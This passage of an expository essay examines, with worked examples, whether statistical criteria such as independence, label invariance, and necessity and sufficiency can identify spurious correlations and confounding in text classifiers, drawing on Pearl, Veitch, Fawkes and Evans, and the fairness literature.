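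*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls the measure-zero result perhaps the most powerful and frequently used defence of faithfulness. Reliable conclusions from finite samples would need the stronger assumption that all these correlations exceed a threshold, and the defence does not extend to that assumption. For neural networks used to learn causal graphs, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues found in *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) that violations are likely at any reasonable dataset size and directly harm the results.

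Near-cancellation may also be less contrived than it seems. *When Dependence Disappears* imagines a population of prey whose growth is related to the number of predators in opposite ways during collapse and recovery. If the two phases last about equally long, the pooled data show almost no relation. The phase plays the same role as the adjective in the grammar. The article argues that many systems pass through such phases because of how they work, without fine-tuning. The phases must still be roughly balanced, which will be true of only some systems.

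A strong correlation between a word and a label is thus worth investigating, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the word has no effect on the label, especially for words such as "not", whose effect depends heavily on context.

### Necessary and sufficient words

To define necessary features such as "not" exactly, Joshi and colleagues compare what would happen if one removed a feature with what would happen if one added it. Let $x$ be a value of the feature $X_i$, such as the presence of "not", and let $c$ be the rest of the text. The probability of necessity (PN) of $x$ for the label $y$ is

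$$PN = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x) \neq y \mid X_i = x,\; c,\; Y = y\big)$$

This starts from a text that has both the feature and the label $y$. It is the probability that the label would change if something else took the feature's place, chosen at random from what fits the context. The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from a text that has neither:

$$PS = P\big(Y(X_i = x) = y \mid X_i \neq x,\; c,\; Y \neq y\big)$$

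The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label $y$. Averaging PS and the probability of necessity (PN) over the relevant contexts gives one value of each for every feature-label pair.

Their two classes of spurious feature both have a low probability of sufficiency (PS). An irrelevant feature, such as the film title "Titanic" in a review, also has a low probability of necessity (PN). Replacing the title with another film's, or adding it to a review, normally leaves the sentiment unchanged. A necessary feature, such as "not" in a sentence that contradicts another only because of the negation, has high PN. By contrast, "the movie is brilliant" has high PS, because adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive.

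These are averages with exceptions. The sentiment of "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" depends on the title it mentions. If a premise says a woman was happy and the hypothesis has her angrily saying "This will not work!", the two would still contradict each other without the "not".

The exact value of PN also depends on what the replacements are sampled from. Joshi and colleagues take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing a shared word with "teacher", "liked" or "guard" changes the label to neutral, but replacing "the actor" with "an actor" does not. They conclude that overlap between the sentences has high PN for entailment, because a random replacement will rarely be a synonym. Estimating PN also requires someone to label the new sentences.

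The distinction is useful because a good model should ignore "Titanic" but not the word "not". Joshi and colleagues object that UIF rarely holds for necessary features. They also point out that the label is not invariant to these features, and conclude that neither criterion fits them.

They are right about invariance, since changing a feature with high PN usually changes the label. But the balanced grammar is an exception to the claim about UIF, because "wasn't" is necessary there but still uninformative on its own.

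Joshi and colleagues also state that a feature with zero PN and zero PS leaves all labels equally probable. The word "pizza" in Eisenstein's grammar is a counterexample. Changing the dish never changes a label, so both probabilities are zero, yet with $\alpha = 0.6$ a review that mentions pizza is positive 80% of the time. But Joshi and colleagues allow for this kind of correlation when they discuss "Titanic", and they attribute it to confounding.

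### Degrees of spuriousness

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - PS$ and call the feature spurious if this is greater than zero, so only a feature that produces the label in every context is not spurious. They admit that this may make all features in language spurious, since context can modify almost anything, and propose in practice to count features with high PS as non-spurious. "Amazing" would be somewhat spurious because of phrases like "hardly amazing", and "pizza" would be completely spurious.

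Few words determine a label alone, so a scale is sensible. But the number on this scale does not distinguish "pizza" from "not", which was the purpose of the classification. PN does distinguish them, and calling both features spurious mostly obscures the difference.

The definition also does not refer to correlation. If $\alpha = 0$, "pizza" no longer predicts anything, but its PS is still zero and its spuriousness is still 1. To define spurious correlations, the definition would also have to require that the feature be informative. When the label causes the feature, the definition has the same problem as label invariance. A symptom has a PS of zero for the disease that produces it, so it counts as completely spurious.

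PS can give odd results even when words do cause the label. In the beta grammar, "wasn't" has a PS of 1 for both the negative and the positive label, whatever $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are, so it is fully sufficient for both and not at all spurious for either. A positive review without "wasn't" must read "was delicious", and changing "was" to "wasn't" makes it negative. A negative review without "wasn't" must read "was disappointing", and the same change makes it positive.

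This is because PS considers only texts that start with the opposite label. It measures whether adding a word can reverse the label, not whether the word reliably indicates the label. "Not" gets a low PS in real language because many sentences have places where adding it doesn't change the label, not simply because it can indicate either label. If the worry is that a model will answer "negative" whenever it sees "not", a more relevant measure would be how often the label is negative across all the contexts in which the word might appear.

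Joshi and colleagues suggest testing a model on an irrelevant feature by changing the feature and checking that the output stays the same. For a necessary feature, they suggest keeping the feature and varying the context, for example by comparing "not good" with "not bad". This inevitably brings in new words, so a model that fails may rely too heavily on "not" or may not understand the words around it. In their experiments, balancing the training data made models insensitive to an irrelevant feature but not to a necessary one.

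## Pearl on why association cannot define confounding

The word "pizza" can predict a label without affecting it, and "wasn't" can affect a label even when the two are not associated. Judea Pearl's work on confounding explains why no statistic can match the causal definition in every case, even one that also considers pairs of words or who wrote each review. Pearl discusses the effects of treatments, mostly in medicine, but the argument carries over if we treat the feature as the treatment and the label as the outcome.

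### The dividing line

Pearl calls a concept associational if one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal otherwise. Correlation, regression, conditional independence and odds ratios are associational, while effects, interventions, randomisation and confounding are causal. "Controlling for" a variable and "holding it constant" are near-synonyms, but the first is associational, because it only means comparing cases with the same value of the variable, and the second is causal, because it means that somebody keeps the variable from changing.

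Pearl lists "spurious correlation" as a causal concept. UIF is associational, so in Pearl's terms it cannot define spurious correlation, though Gardner and colleagues are free to use the term differently. More importantly, Pearl derives a rule from the division between associational and causal concepts, which is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. UIF therefore implies nothing about what would happen if a word were different, unless one adds an assumption about how the texts and labels came about.

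The assumption that a treatment doesn't change a patient's gender matters as much with a million patients as with a hundred. Pearl contrasts it with the prior beliefs in a Bayesian analysis, which usually matter less as data accumulate.

Pearl uses the rule to reject a common definition of a confounder as any variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome. If the definition were correct, researchers could find the confounders in their data, adjust for them and obtain causal effects without any causal assumption. This argument holds only if the rule does, but there is also a direct counterexample. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure is associated with both the drug and recovery, but it is not a confounder because the drug acts through it.

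### The same numbers and opposite decisions

Pearl (2011), in *Simpson's Paradox*, supports the rule with an example of 80 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered more often overall but less often within each group. Suppose group 1 is the men and group 2 the women. Men were more likely to take the drug and more likely to recover with or without it, so gender is a confounder. Each group makes up half of the patients, so if everybody took the drug, $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 40\%$ would recover. If nobody took it, $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 50\%$ would recover, so the drug does harm.

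Now suppose the groups differ in blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure leaves out this part of the benefit. If there are no confounders, the bottom row is correct, and the drug raises recovery from 40% to 50%.

The statisticians Lindley and Novick had already shown in 1981, with an example from agriculture, that the same data can call for opposite decisions. They explained the difference without appealing to causation, which they considered poorly defined. Pearl adds a causal model in which the grouping variable can come before the treatment, as gender does, and the combined figures are still the right ones, so the order of the variables is not enough to determine which figures to use.

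Someone who wants to know whether a word affects a label faces the same choice. They can compare reviews within each website or across all of them, and the right comparison depends on how the website, the word and the label are causally related.

### Two definitions of "no confounding"

In *Simpson's Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility* (2013), a chapter of the book *Causality*, Pearl examines whether statistical criteria could replace the causal definition of confounding. By the causal definition, X and Y are not confounded if

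$$P(Y = y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y = y \mid X = x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

For the header and the condition in the hospital notes, the left side was 0.5 and the right side 0.74, so they are confounded. The correlation there was entirely spurious, because the left side did not depend on the header at all. (The equation also fails for a symptom and the disease that causes it, although they need not have a common cause. Research on treatments usually avoids this case by assuming that the treatment comes before the outcome.)

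Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, define confounding more narrowly, in terms of a single summary of the outcome. A comparison of two groups of patients can then be confounded for five-year survival but not for ten-year survival. They also point out that individual effects can cancel out without confounding, as in the bet on a coin flip. A feature can therefore change the label of every example even though it is independent of the label and unconfounded with it.

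The statistical criterion considers every variable Z that X does not affect. It declares X and Y unconfounded if each Z satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- Z is independent of X.
- Z is independent of Y given X.

Excluding variables that X affects resolves the blood pressure example, though it already requires some causal knowledge. Pearl identifies four ways the criterion still fails, two where it misses real confounding and two where it indicates confounding that doesn't exist.

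### When the criterion misses confounding

Pearl calls one of the failures "marginality", because the criterion tests each variable by itself. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and X happens when they match and Y when they differ. X and Y never happen together, so seeing X lowers the probability of Y from 1/2 to 0. Making X happen would leave the probability of Y at 1/2, because only the coins determine Y. X and Y are therefore confounded. But knowing the result of one coin leaves the probability of X at 1/2, so each coin satisfies the first condition and the criterion fails to detect the confounding.

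In a labelled data set, the coins could be two settings of an annotation project, such as which of two instruction sheets and which of two source websites a worker received. Together, the settings might determine whether a text contains a certain word and what label it gets, yet an audit that checked one setting at a time would find no association. The example requires balance, because if one coin landed heads 60% of the time, the other would help to predict X. But people who run annotation projects often balance such settings on purpose.

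Testing groups of variables would detect the confounding by the two coins but would give false positives in other cases. If one variable affects only X and another affects only Y, the pair is associated with X, and also with Y given X, even though X and Y are not confounded.

Considering variables one at a time can also mislead someone who has the correct causal graph. *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) discusses a study of whether antihistamines affect asthma in schoolchildren. Sensitive airways make children more likely to take antihistamines and to develop asthma, so airway sensitivity is a confounder. But airway sensitivity depends on air pollution, which also affects antihistamine use, and on the child's sex, which also affects asthma. Adjusting for airway sensitivity alone conditions on a collider and makes pollution and sex dependent. This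 opens a new path from antihistamines to asthma, so one has to adjust for pollution or sex as well.

The criterion also makes the closed-world assumption that the list of variables to test is complete. Suppose the hospital notes recorded each patient's sex but not the hospital, and sex was unrelated to both the header and the condition. Every recorded variable would pass the test, but the hospital would still confound the header and the condition.

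People who list possible confounders may leave some out. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes finding the missing ones by showing experts a treated and an untreated patient and asking why the decisions differed, rather than asking them to name confounders in the abstract. One could similarly ask the writers of a language data set why they used a word in one text and not in another, though they may be less aware of their reasons than a doctor choosing a treatment.

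### When the criterion reports confounding that isn't there

A barren proxy is a variable that affects neither X nor Y but is associated with both through other variables. Imagine reviewers who are young or old and who got good or bad service, with all four combinations equally common. Only the young ones mention pizza, and only those who got good service write positive reviews. A reviewer posts a photo if they are young or got good service:

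| Reviewer | Mentions pizza | Verdict | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, good service | Yes | Positive | Yes |
| Young, bad service | Yes | Negative | Yes |
| Old, good service | No | Positive | Yes |
| Old, bad service | No | Negative | No |

Pizza and the verdict are independent, have no common cause and do not affect each other. But photos are associated with pizza, and also with the verdict among reviews that don't mention pizza, so pizza and the verdict count as confounded under the criterion. Adjusting for photos would create a spurious correlation, because among reviews with photos, half of those that mention pizza are positive, compared with all of those that don't.

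*Barren proxies* (2013), a blog post on statistics, agrees that conditioning on such variables requires care but objects that almost every measured variable is one. Doctors measure blood glucose in a drop that has already left the body, so the glucose in the drop can no longer affect the patient. The measurement is useful because it closely reflects the glucose still in the body. On this view, the important question is whether the measurement is reliable, including under interventions. *Confounder Selection* (2022), a review of methods, similarly notes that adjusting for proxies of unmeasured confounders tends to reduce bias.

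This is a fair objection to avoiding barren proxies altogether, but the criterion still fails. Posting a photo reflects one cause of mentioning pizza and a different cause of the verdict, so it isn't a proxy for a confounder, but the associations alone do not distinguish it from a useful proxy. In text data, most recorded background information is probably a proxy of some kind, such as the name of a website for the sort of people who write there.

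The remaining failure is incidental cancellation. A confounder can cancel a real effect, as with the drug given to sicker patients, but two confounders can also cancel each other. Let Z, W, N and M be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$X := Z + W + N, \qquad Y := bX + Z - W + M$$

Z and W each influence both X and Y. But $\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z - W) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so their joint contribution to Y is independent of X, and the observed relation between X and Y has the correct slope $b$. By the causal definition there is no confounding, yet Z violates both conditions of the criterion. Adjusting for Z but not W would give the slope $b - 1/2$, because among cases with the same Z, one more unit of X comes with half a unit more of W on average.

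Suppose that on a review website, students mention pizza more often than other people and give higher ratings, while tourists also mention it more often but give lower ratings. If the two effects happen to cancel out, the word "pizza" does not predict the rating. On a similar website without tourists, it would predict a higher rating.

Biases in two probabilities can also cancel when the probabilities are compared. Suppose 60% of patients would recover with a drug and 40% without it, but the records show 70% and 50%. The difference of 20 points is correct, although both recorded percentages are wrong. Partly because of such cases, *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) finds that definitions based on a single measure of effect fail. The case is confounded under Pearl's equation, which requires every probability to match.

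Another common statistical criterion is whether an estimate changes when one adjusts for a variable. Greenland, Robins and Pearl complain that researchers often treat such a change as the same thing as confounding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of recovery in two groups, shows why they shouldn't. Suppose a randomised trial has equal numbers of mild and severe cases. The drug raises recovery from 50% to 90% in mild cases and from 10% to 50% in severe ones, which is an odds ratio of 9 in both. Overall, recovery rises from 30% to 70%, and

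$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.3/0.7} \approx 5.4$$

The estimate changes from 5.4 to 9 after adjusting for severity, although randomisation has ruled out confounding.

### Why the statisticians were almost right

In the title of one part of the chapter, Pearl says that there is no statistical test for confounding, but that the many people who believe in one are "almost right". His reason for calling them almost right depends on the difference between stable and incidental unbiasedness. An estimate is stably unbiased under a set of assumptions if the equation for no confounding holds in every causal model that satisfies them. If the assumptions are a causal graph, the equation must hold for every choice of functions and probabilities that fits the graph. The example of the website with students and tourists does not meet this requirement, because "pizza" and the verdict become confounded as soon as the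 proportions change.

A graph shows directly whether an effect is stably unconfounded. Greenland, Pearl and Robins delete all arrows leaving the treatment and check whether the treatment and the outcome still have a common cause. If no common cause remains, there is no confounding, whatever the model's parameter values. The procedure assumes that the treatment precedes the outcome and that the data are not a selected sample.

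Stability also makes part of the old criterion valid without the full graph. Suppose we know that the graph has no cycles, that X does not affect Z, and that Z affects Y. If Z violates both conditions, then X and Y are not stably unconfounded. Z can be associated with X only if it affects X or shares a cause with it. In either case, if Z also affects Y other than through X, then X and Y have a common cause. If Z affects Y only through X, it should give no further information about Y once we know X, unless X and Y have a common cause.

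The requirement that Z affect Y excludes barren proxies like the photo, and the weaker conclusion allows for cancellation. Pearl writes that such tests can reveal "either instability or bias". They are only partly statistical, because they require knowing how Z relates to X and Y.

In the hospital notes example, a header does not affect which hospital a patient goes to, and in the model the hospital affects the condition. The hospital violates both conditions of the test because it predicts the header and, among notes with a header, the condition. An auditor could therefore conclude that the header and the condition are either confounded or unconfounded only by coincidence. If the hospital had passed the test, the auditor could not have ruled out confounding, since other variables might act jointly, like the two coins, or be missing from the records.

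### One table from two causal models

The dividing line applies to label invariance as well as to confounding. Let A be 1 if a review contains "wasn't" and 0 if it contains "was". Let B be 1 for "delicious" and 0 for "disappointing", and let Y be 1 if the review is positive.

| Review | A | B | Y | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was disappointing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| was delicious | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
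| wasn't disappointing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| wasn't delicious | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

This is the balanced version of Eisenstein's grammar, in which UIF holds for both words. Any two of the three variables are independent, and together they determine the third. Two different causal models produce exactly this table:

$$\text{Text first: } A, B \text{ are fair coins and } Y := A \oplus B$$

$$\text{Label first: } Y, A \text{ are fair coins and } B := Y \oplus A$$

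In the text-first model, an annotator decides the label from the words, so changing either word flips every label. In the label-first model, the writer starts with an opinion, decides at random whether to use negation, and then picks the adjective that expresses the opinion. Changing a word afterwards does not change the opinion, so the label is invariant to both words.

Anything one calculates from the table, however complicated, has the same value in both models. No such calculation can therefore show whether the label is invariant. This completes the proof, and it doesn't depend on the exact balance of the table. For any joint distribution of texts and labels, one can write a model that first draws a label and then draws a text from $P(X \mid Y)$. In that model the label is invariant to every word. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* presents a general theorem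 that observations virtually always leave questions about interventions undetermined, and that interventions do the same for questions about counterfactuals. (Fawkes and Evans use the variety of models behind one distribution in their work on trained models.)

Eisenstein remarks that a feature can have a causally spurious correlation with the label only if it depends on the label. For a single feature this is true by definition, since correlation requires dependence. But a program can still exploit features that are individually uninformative about the label. In the label-first model, a program that computes $A \oplus B$ always predicts the label correctly, although the label is invariant to both $A$ and $B$ and independent of each.

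In this example the opinion causes the choice of adjective, so one might say that nothing is spurious, but a common cause can produce the same table. Suppose that all patients at one hospital have a condition and no patients at another do. Half of the notes at each hospital have a header, and half have the date at the top. The notes with a header have the date at the top at the first hospital and at the bottom at the second. Neither the header nor the position of the date predicts the condition alone, but together they identify the hospital and so the condition. A program could diagnose every patient at these two hospitals correctly from the layout and still be useless at a third.

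Eisenstein's remark is still true if the combination of header and date counts as a feature. But UIF does not cover such combinations, and balancing all of them would leave a model nothing to learn.

### Recent tests for hidden confounding

Researchers have published several statistical tests for unmeasured confounders. These tests do not refute Pearl, because they rely on data or assumptions beyond the joint distribution of the treatment $X$ and the outcome $Y$. Any such distribution fits a model without confounding, in which one first draws $X$ and then draws $Y$ from $P(Y \mid X)$.

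One solution is to use experimental data. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) tests for unmeasured confounders using data from both an observational study and a randomised trial. In the trial, unlike in the observational study, chance decides who gets the treatment. Checking the observational study against the trial also requires assuming that the two are comparable in other respects, for example that the treatment works the same way in both populations.

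*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) presents a test for confounding that requires data from several environments but no trial. Suppose hospitals differ in how readily their doctors prescribe a drug and in how well their patients recover, and these two differences are unrelated. If an unrecorded variable such as severity influences both prescribing and recovery, it affects the estimates of both mechanisms, so the estimates can vary together across hospitals. The test looks for this dependence. It assumes that the true mechanisms vary independently, which might be false if, say, the better hospitals also prescribed more. The test can provide evidence of confounding, but passing it does not establish that there is none.

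*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) criticises tests of this kind because sufficiently varied environments are hard to find in practice. It also criticises single-environment tests because they rely on untestable assumptions about the data and work poorly when relationships are nonlinear. It proposes a method for nonlinear data from one environment, based on kernel regression, a flexible way of fitting curves. Such a method must still restrict the possible causal models, since otherwise an unconfounded model can fit any data.

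Statistical tests can also shorten a list of possible confounders. *Confounder Selection* describes a procedure that discards variables one at a time if they are irrelevant to the treatment or to the outcome. The shortened list is adequate only if the original list was, and the procedure doesn't check whether it was.

Experiments are often easier with language data than in medicine. Researchers can insert or remove a word at random and have annotators label the edited texts without seeing the originals. This estimates $P(Y \mid do(X))$ for the annotators' labels, which researchers can compare with $P(Y \mid X)$ in unedited text. The experiment measures an average effect, so finding no effect would not prove label invariance. It also doesn't work if the label is the writer's own opinion, because annotators can only guess at it.

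## What independence in the data says about a model's invariance

No statistic can establish whether a label is invariant to a feature, and testing a trained model on edited texts is only as reliable as the edits. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of a model's invariance in unedited data. They found that if a model $f$ is invariant to an attribute $Z$, its outputs must satisfy a particular independence condition with respect to $Z$. This condition, called the independence signature, depends on the causal graph.

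### Deriving the signatures

An invariant model's output depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence. Any independence between $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ therefore also holds between $f(X)$ and $Z$, and we can find these independences by following paths in the graph.

In anti-causal data, the label $Y$ influences the text. $Y$ and $Z$ may have a common cause $U$, or both may affect whether an example is included in the data. $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are then connected by up to three paths:

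- $X_Z^{\perp} \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$
- $X_Z^{\perp} \leftarrow Y \rightarrow \text{included} \leftarrow Z$
- $X_Z^{\perp} \leftarrow Y \rightarrow X_{Y \wedge Z} \leftarrow Z$

All of these paths pass through $Y$, and $Y$ is never a collider on them. Conditioning on $Y$ blocks them all, so an invariant model satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

In causal data, the text influences the label, so the arrow runs from $X_Z^{\perp}$ to $Y$. If there is confounding but no selection, the paths between $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are $X_Z^{\perp} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow X_{Y \wedge Z} \leftarrow Z$. $Y$ is a collider on both, so they are blocked unless we condition on it. An invariant model therefore satisfies $f(X) \perp Z$.

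Selection can make a model's output correlate with sentiment even if the model does not use sentiment. Suppose a website deletes negative reviews that nobody found helpful. The remaining negative reviews were all helpful, so they cover useful topics more often than the positive reviews do. A model that uses only the topic will then give different average outputs for the two groups. Comparing only helpful reviews removes the difference, which suggests the condition $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. But conditioning on $Y$ also opens the two paths on which it is a collider. For example, if enthusiastic reviewers write in more detail and readers value detail, a helpful negative review is more likely than a helpful positive one to owe its votes to its topic. Veitch and colleagues therefore assume that there is no confounding and that the association is purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text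 provides no further information about the label given $Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp}$.

| Data | Signature of an invariant model |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Causal, confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal, selection but no confounding, purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

Fawkes and Evans derive these conditions from a more general rule. If adjusting for some variables gives the correct effect of $Z$ on the output, an invariant model's output must be independent of $Z$ given those variables, because $Z$ has no effect on that output.

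The graphs of Veitch and colleagues do not allow $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ to have a common cause of their own, an omission they call their main limitation. But the season, for example, might influence both what people review and how cheerful they are. Topic and sentiment would then be correlated, and a model required to satisfy $f(X) \perp Z$ could not make full use of the topic, even though sentiment does not influence it.

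### Using the wrong signature

Suppose we have reviews of 100 comedies, 80 of them good, and 100 horror films, 20 of them good. The data is anti-causal, and a model predicts every rating correctly from phrases that do not depend on genre. The model is invariant to genre, but it labels 20% of the comedies and 80% of the horror films bad, so it violates $f(X) \perp Z$.

Enforcing $f(X) \perp Z$ here would rule out this model. One replacement gives every film the same rating, so it is invariant but useless. Another calls 60 of the good comedies bad along with the bad films, so that it calls 80% of the films in each genre bad. It has to recognise comedies to do this, so enforcing the wrong independence has made the model depend on genre.

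The opposite mistake is possible in causal data. Suppose that users of one website write only positive reviews and find every review helpful. Users of another write only negative reviews and find a review helpful only if it compares the product with others. Half of the reviews on each site contain a comparison. A model that predicts "helpful" for reviews with a comparison does not use sentiment and satisfies $f(X) \perp Z$. But only half of the helpful positive reviews contain a comparison, while all of the helpful negative ones do, so enforcing $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ would penalise the model.

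Enforcing both conditions to be safe can leave a model unable to predict the label. In the film example, suppose a model labels a share $g$ of the good films and a share $b$ of the bad films as bad. The condition $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ requires these shares to be the same in each genre, so the model labels $0.8g + 0.2b$ of the comedies and $0.2g + 0.8b$ of the horror films as bad. The condition $f(X) \perp Z$ requires these two amounts to be equal. They are equal only if $g = b$, which means the model labels good films as bad just as often as it does bad films.

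### Independence without invariance

A model can have the right signature without being invariant. Suppose half of the reviews with British spelling are short, as are half of those with American spelling. A model labels a review positive if it is short and uses British spelling, or long and uses American spelling. It labels half of the reviews in each group positive, so its output is independent of the spelling, but changing a review's spelling always flips the output.

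Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Invariance must hold for each example, whereas a signature only describes groups of examples. An independence can also hold even though $Z$ affects the output, for instance if the data lack some values of $Z$ or the graph omits a common cause. They still consider the signature "in some sense the closest proxy" for invariance available from observational data.

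Fawkes and Evans calculated how much independence and counterfactual invariance can differ. If $Z$ and the output are each 0 or 1 and there is no confounding, every case belongs to one of four types: its output is always 0, always 1, the same as $Z$, or the opposite of $Z$.

Suppose the output is independent of $Z$ and is 0 with probability $p$. Let $\lambda$ be the share of cases whose output is always 0. When $Z = 0$, the only other cases with output 0 are those that copy $Z$, so their share is $p - \lambda$. When $Z = 1$, the only others are those that reverse $Z$, so their share is also $p - \lambda$. This leaves $1 - 2p + \lambda$ for the cases that are always 1. The share of cases that $Z$ does not affect is therefore

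$$P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = \lambda + (1 - 2p + \lambda) = 1 - 2p + 2\lambda$$

where $Y$ stands for the output. The data determine $p$ but not $\lambda$, which can take any value from $\max(0, 2p-1)$ to $p$.

| | Always 0 | Always 1 | Same as $Z$ | Opposite of $Z$ | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$, smallest $\lambda$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $p = 0.5$, largest $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
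| $p = 0.9$, smallest $\lambda$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $p = 0.9$, largest $\lambda$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the output is 0 in half of cases, $Z$ might affect every case or none. If it is 0 in 90% of cases, $Z$ can affect at most 20% of them, because an affected case has output 1 under one of the two values of $Z$, and only 10% of cases have output 1 under each value. This limit is not due to independence, since a similar one would hold without it. If the output were 0 in 90% of cases under one value and 85% under the other, at most 25% of cases could be affected.

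In that unequal example, $Z$ must affect the output in at least 5% of cases to produce the difference. So, without confounding, a dependence between the output and $Z$ proves that the model is not invariant and gives the minimum number of outputs that must change with $Z$. If the output and $Z$ are independent, that minimum is zero, but some outputs could still change.

Adding more variables does not help. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences limits how often a binary output changes. They also show that exact invariance has measure zero among discrete models with the required independences. In the example, invariance requires $\lambda = p$, a single point in an interval. The table shows that independence does not guarantee approximate invariance either.

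Invariant functions of discrete variables almost always use only variables that $Z$ does not influence. Fawkes and Evans therefore conclude that someone with only observational data can hardly ever do better than leave out the variables that $Z$ does influence. How restrictive this is for text depends on what counts as a variable. If the whole review is one variable, genre influences it, so only constant models remain. But if each word is a variable, a model can still use the words that genre does not influence.

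### When independence is enough

Quinzan and colleagues nevertheless give an independence that is sufficient for their version of invariance. Let $A$ be the attribute, $W$ the facts we have observed about a case, and $S$ a set of variables whose adjustment gives the correct joint effect of $A$ and $W$ on the outcome. If a model's output $\hat{Y}$ satisfies

$$\hat{Y} \perp (A, W) \mid S$$

then $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually invariant to $A$ given $W$. The theorem assumes that one knows the causal graph and that the observed direct causes of each variable in $W$ (other than $A$) are themselves in $A$ or $W$. It also assumes that each of these variables is an injective function of its noise term. Once we know its causes, different noise values must give different values of the variable, so that we can work out the noise from what we observe. The equation $X = A + U$ has this property. If we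 observed only whether $A + U$ is positive, many values of $U$ would fit the same observation.

This theorem does not contradict Fawkes and Evans, because it concerns equal distributions rather than equality in every case. Fawkes and Evans prove that if adjusting for $W$ gives the correct effect of $Z$ on $Y$, then $Y \perp Z \mid W$ is equivalent to $Y$ having the same distribution under each value of $Z$, given $W$. The equivalence fails if $W$ contains a variable through which $Z$ affects $Y$. We then need to know what that variable would have been under another value of $Z$, and we cannot learn this from any further independences in the data. The injectivity assumption helps by removing the uncertainty about the noise. Quinzan and colleagues call the assumption strong, though it holds for the widely used additive-noise models.

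Their condition is also much stricter than the signatures. In the spelling example, the output is independent of the spelling until we adjust for length, which exposes the problem. But the condition can also rule out most useful models. If all of a model's inputs are in $A$, $W$ or $S$, its output can be independent of $A$ and $W$ given $S$ only if it effectively depends on $S$ alone. In the main example of Quinzan and colleagues, $A$ does not influence $S$, so this agrees with the finding that invariant functions use only unaffected variables.

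The theorem applies to the text examples of Veitch and colleagues only if we assume that the attribute and the label are unconfounded, which excludes one of the main sources of spurious correlations. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in deep learning, shows that, in an anti-causal model, an independence given the label removes certain effects on the prediction that run through the unwanted variables. This result, like the theorem of Quinzan and colleagues, concerns probabilities in groups of cases, so effects on individual cases could still cancel out within a group.

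### The same dispute about fairness

When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race, fairness researchers call $f(X) \perp Z$ demographic parity and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ equalized odds. Kusner and colleagues call invariance to $Z$ counterfactual fairness.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the complicated causal definition adds little to the simple statistical one. They reason that a counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background factors unrelated to the protected attribute, so its distribution is the same in every group. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treat its output as a person's background factor $u$, and define a new predictor that returns $u$. Changing the person's protected attribute while holding $u$ fixed does not change the prediction, so the new predictor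 is counterfactually fair.

The construction works because Rosenblatt and Witter choose the causal model themselves. They acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is specified in advance. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. A predictor that satisfies parity can be unfair in the causal model that describes the actual people.

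Silva's counterexample can be illustrated with test scores that average 60 in group 0 and 70 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in both and no confounding between group and score. A predictor returns the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds their group's average. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so it satisfies parity. Someone in group 0 with a score of 80 gets a prediction of 2. If the scores that the same person would have in the two groups are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, this person's prediction in group 1 would have mean $2\rho$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. With $\rho = 1$ it is exactly 2, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. With $\rho = 0.5$ it averages 1, and with $\rho = 0$ it averages 0. We never see the same person's score in both groups, so the data are compatible with all three values of $\rho$.

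Parity does imply counterfactual fairness under stronger assumptions. In the car insurance example, where $X = A + U$, $X - A$ satisfies parity and is also counterfactually fair because it equals $U$, the driver's aggressiveness. But the equation assumes that a driver's $U$ would have been the same had they belonged to another race. If $U$ could have been different, $X - A$ might still satisfy parity without being fair, and no experiment could distinguish the two situations. Silva concludes that the implication depends on the causal assumptions.

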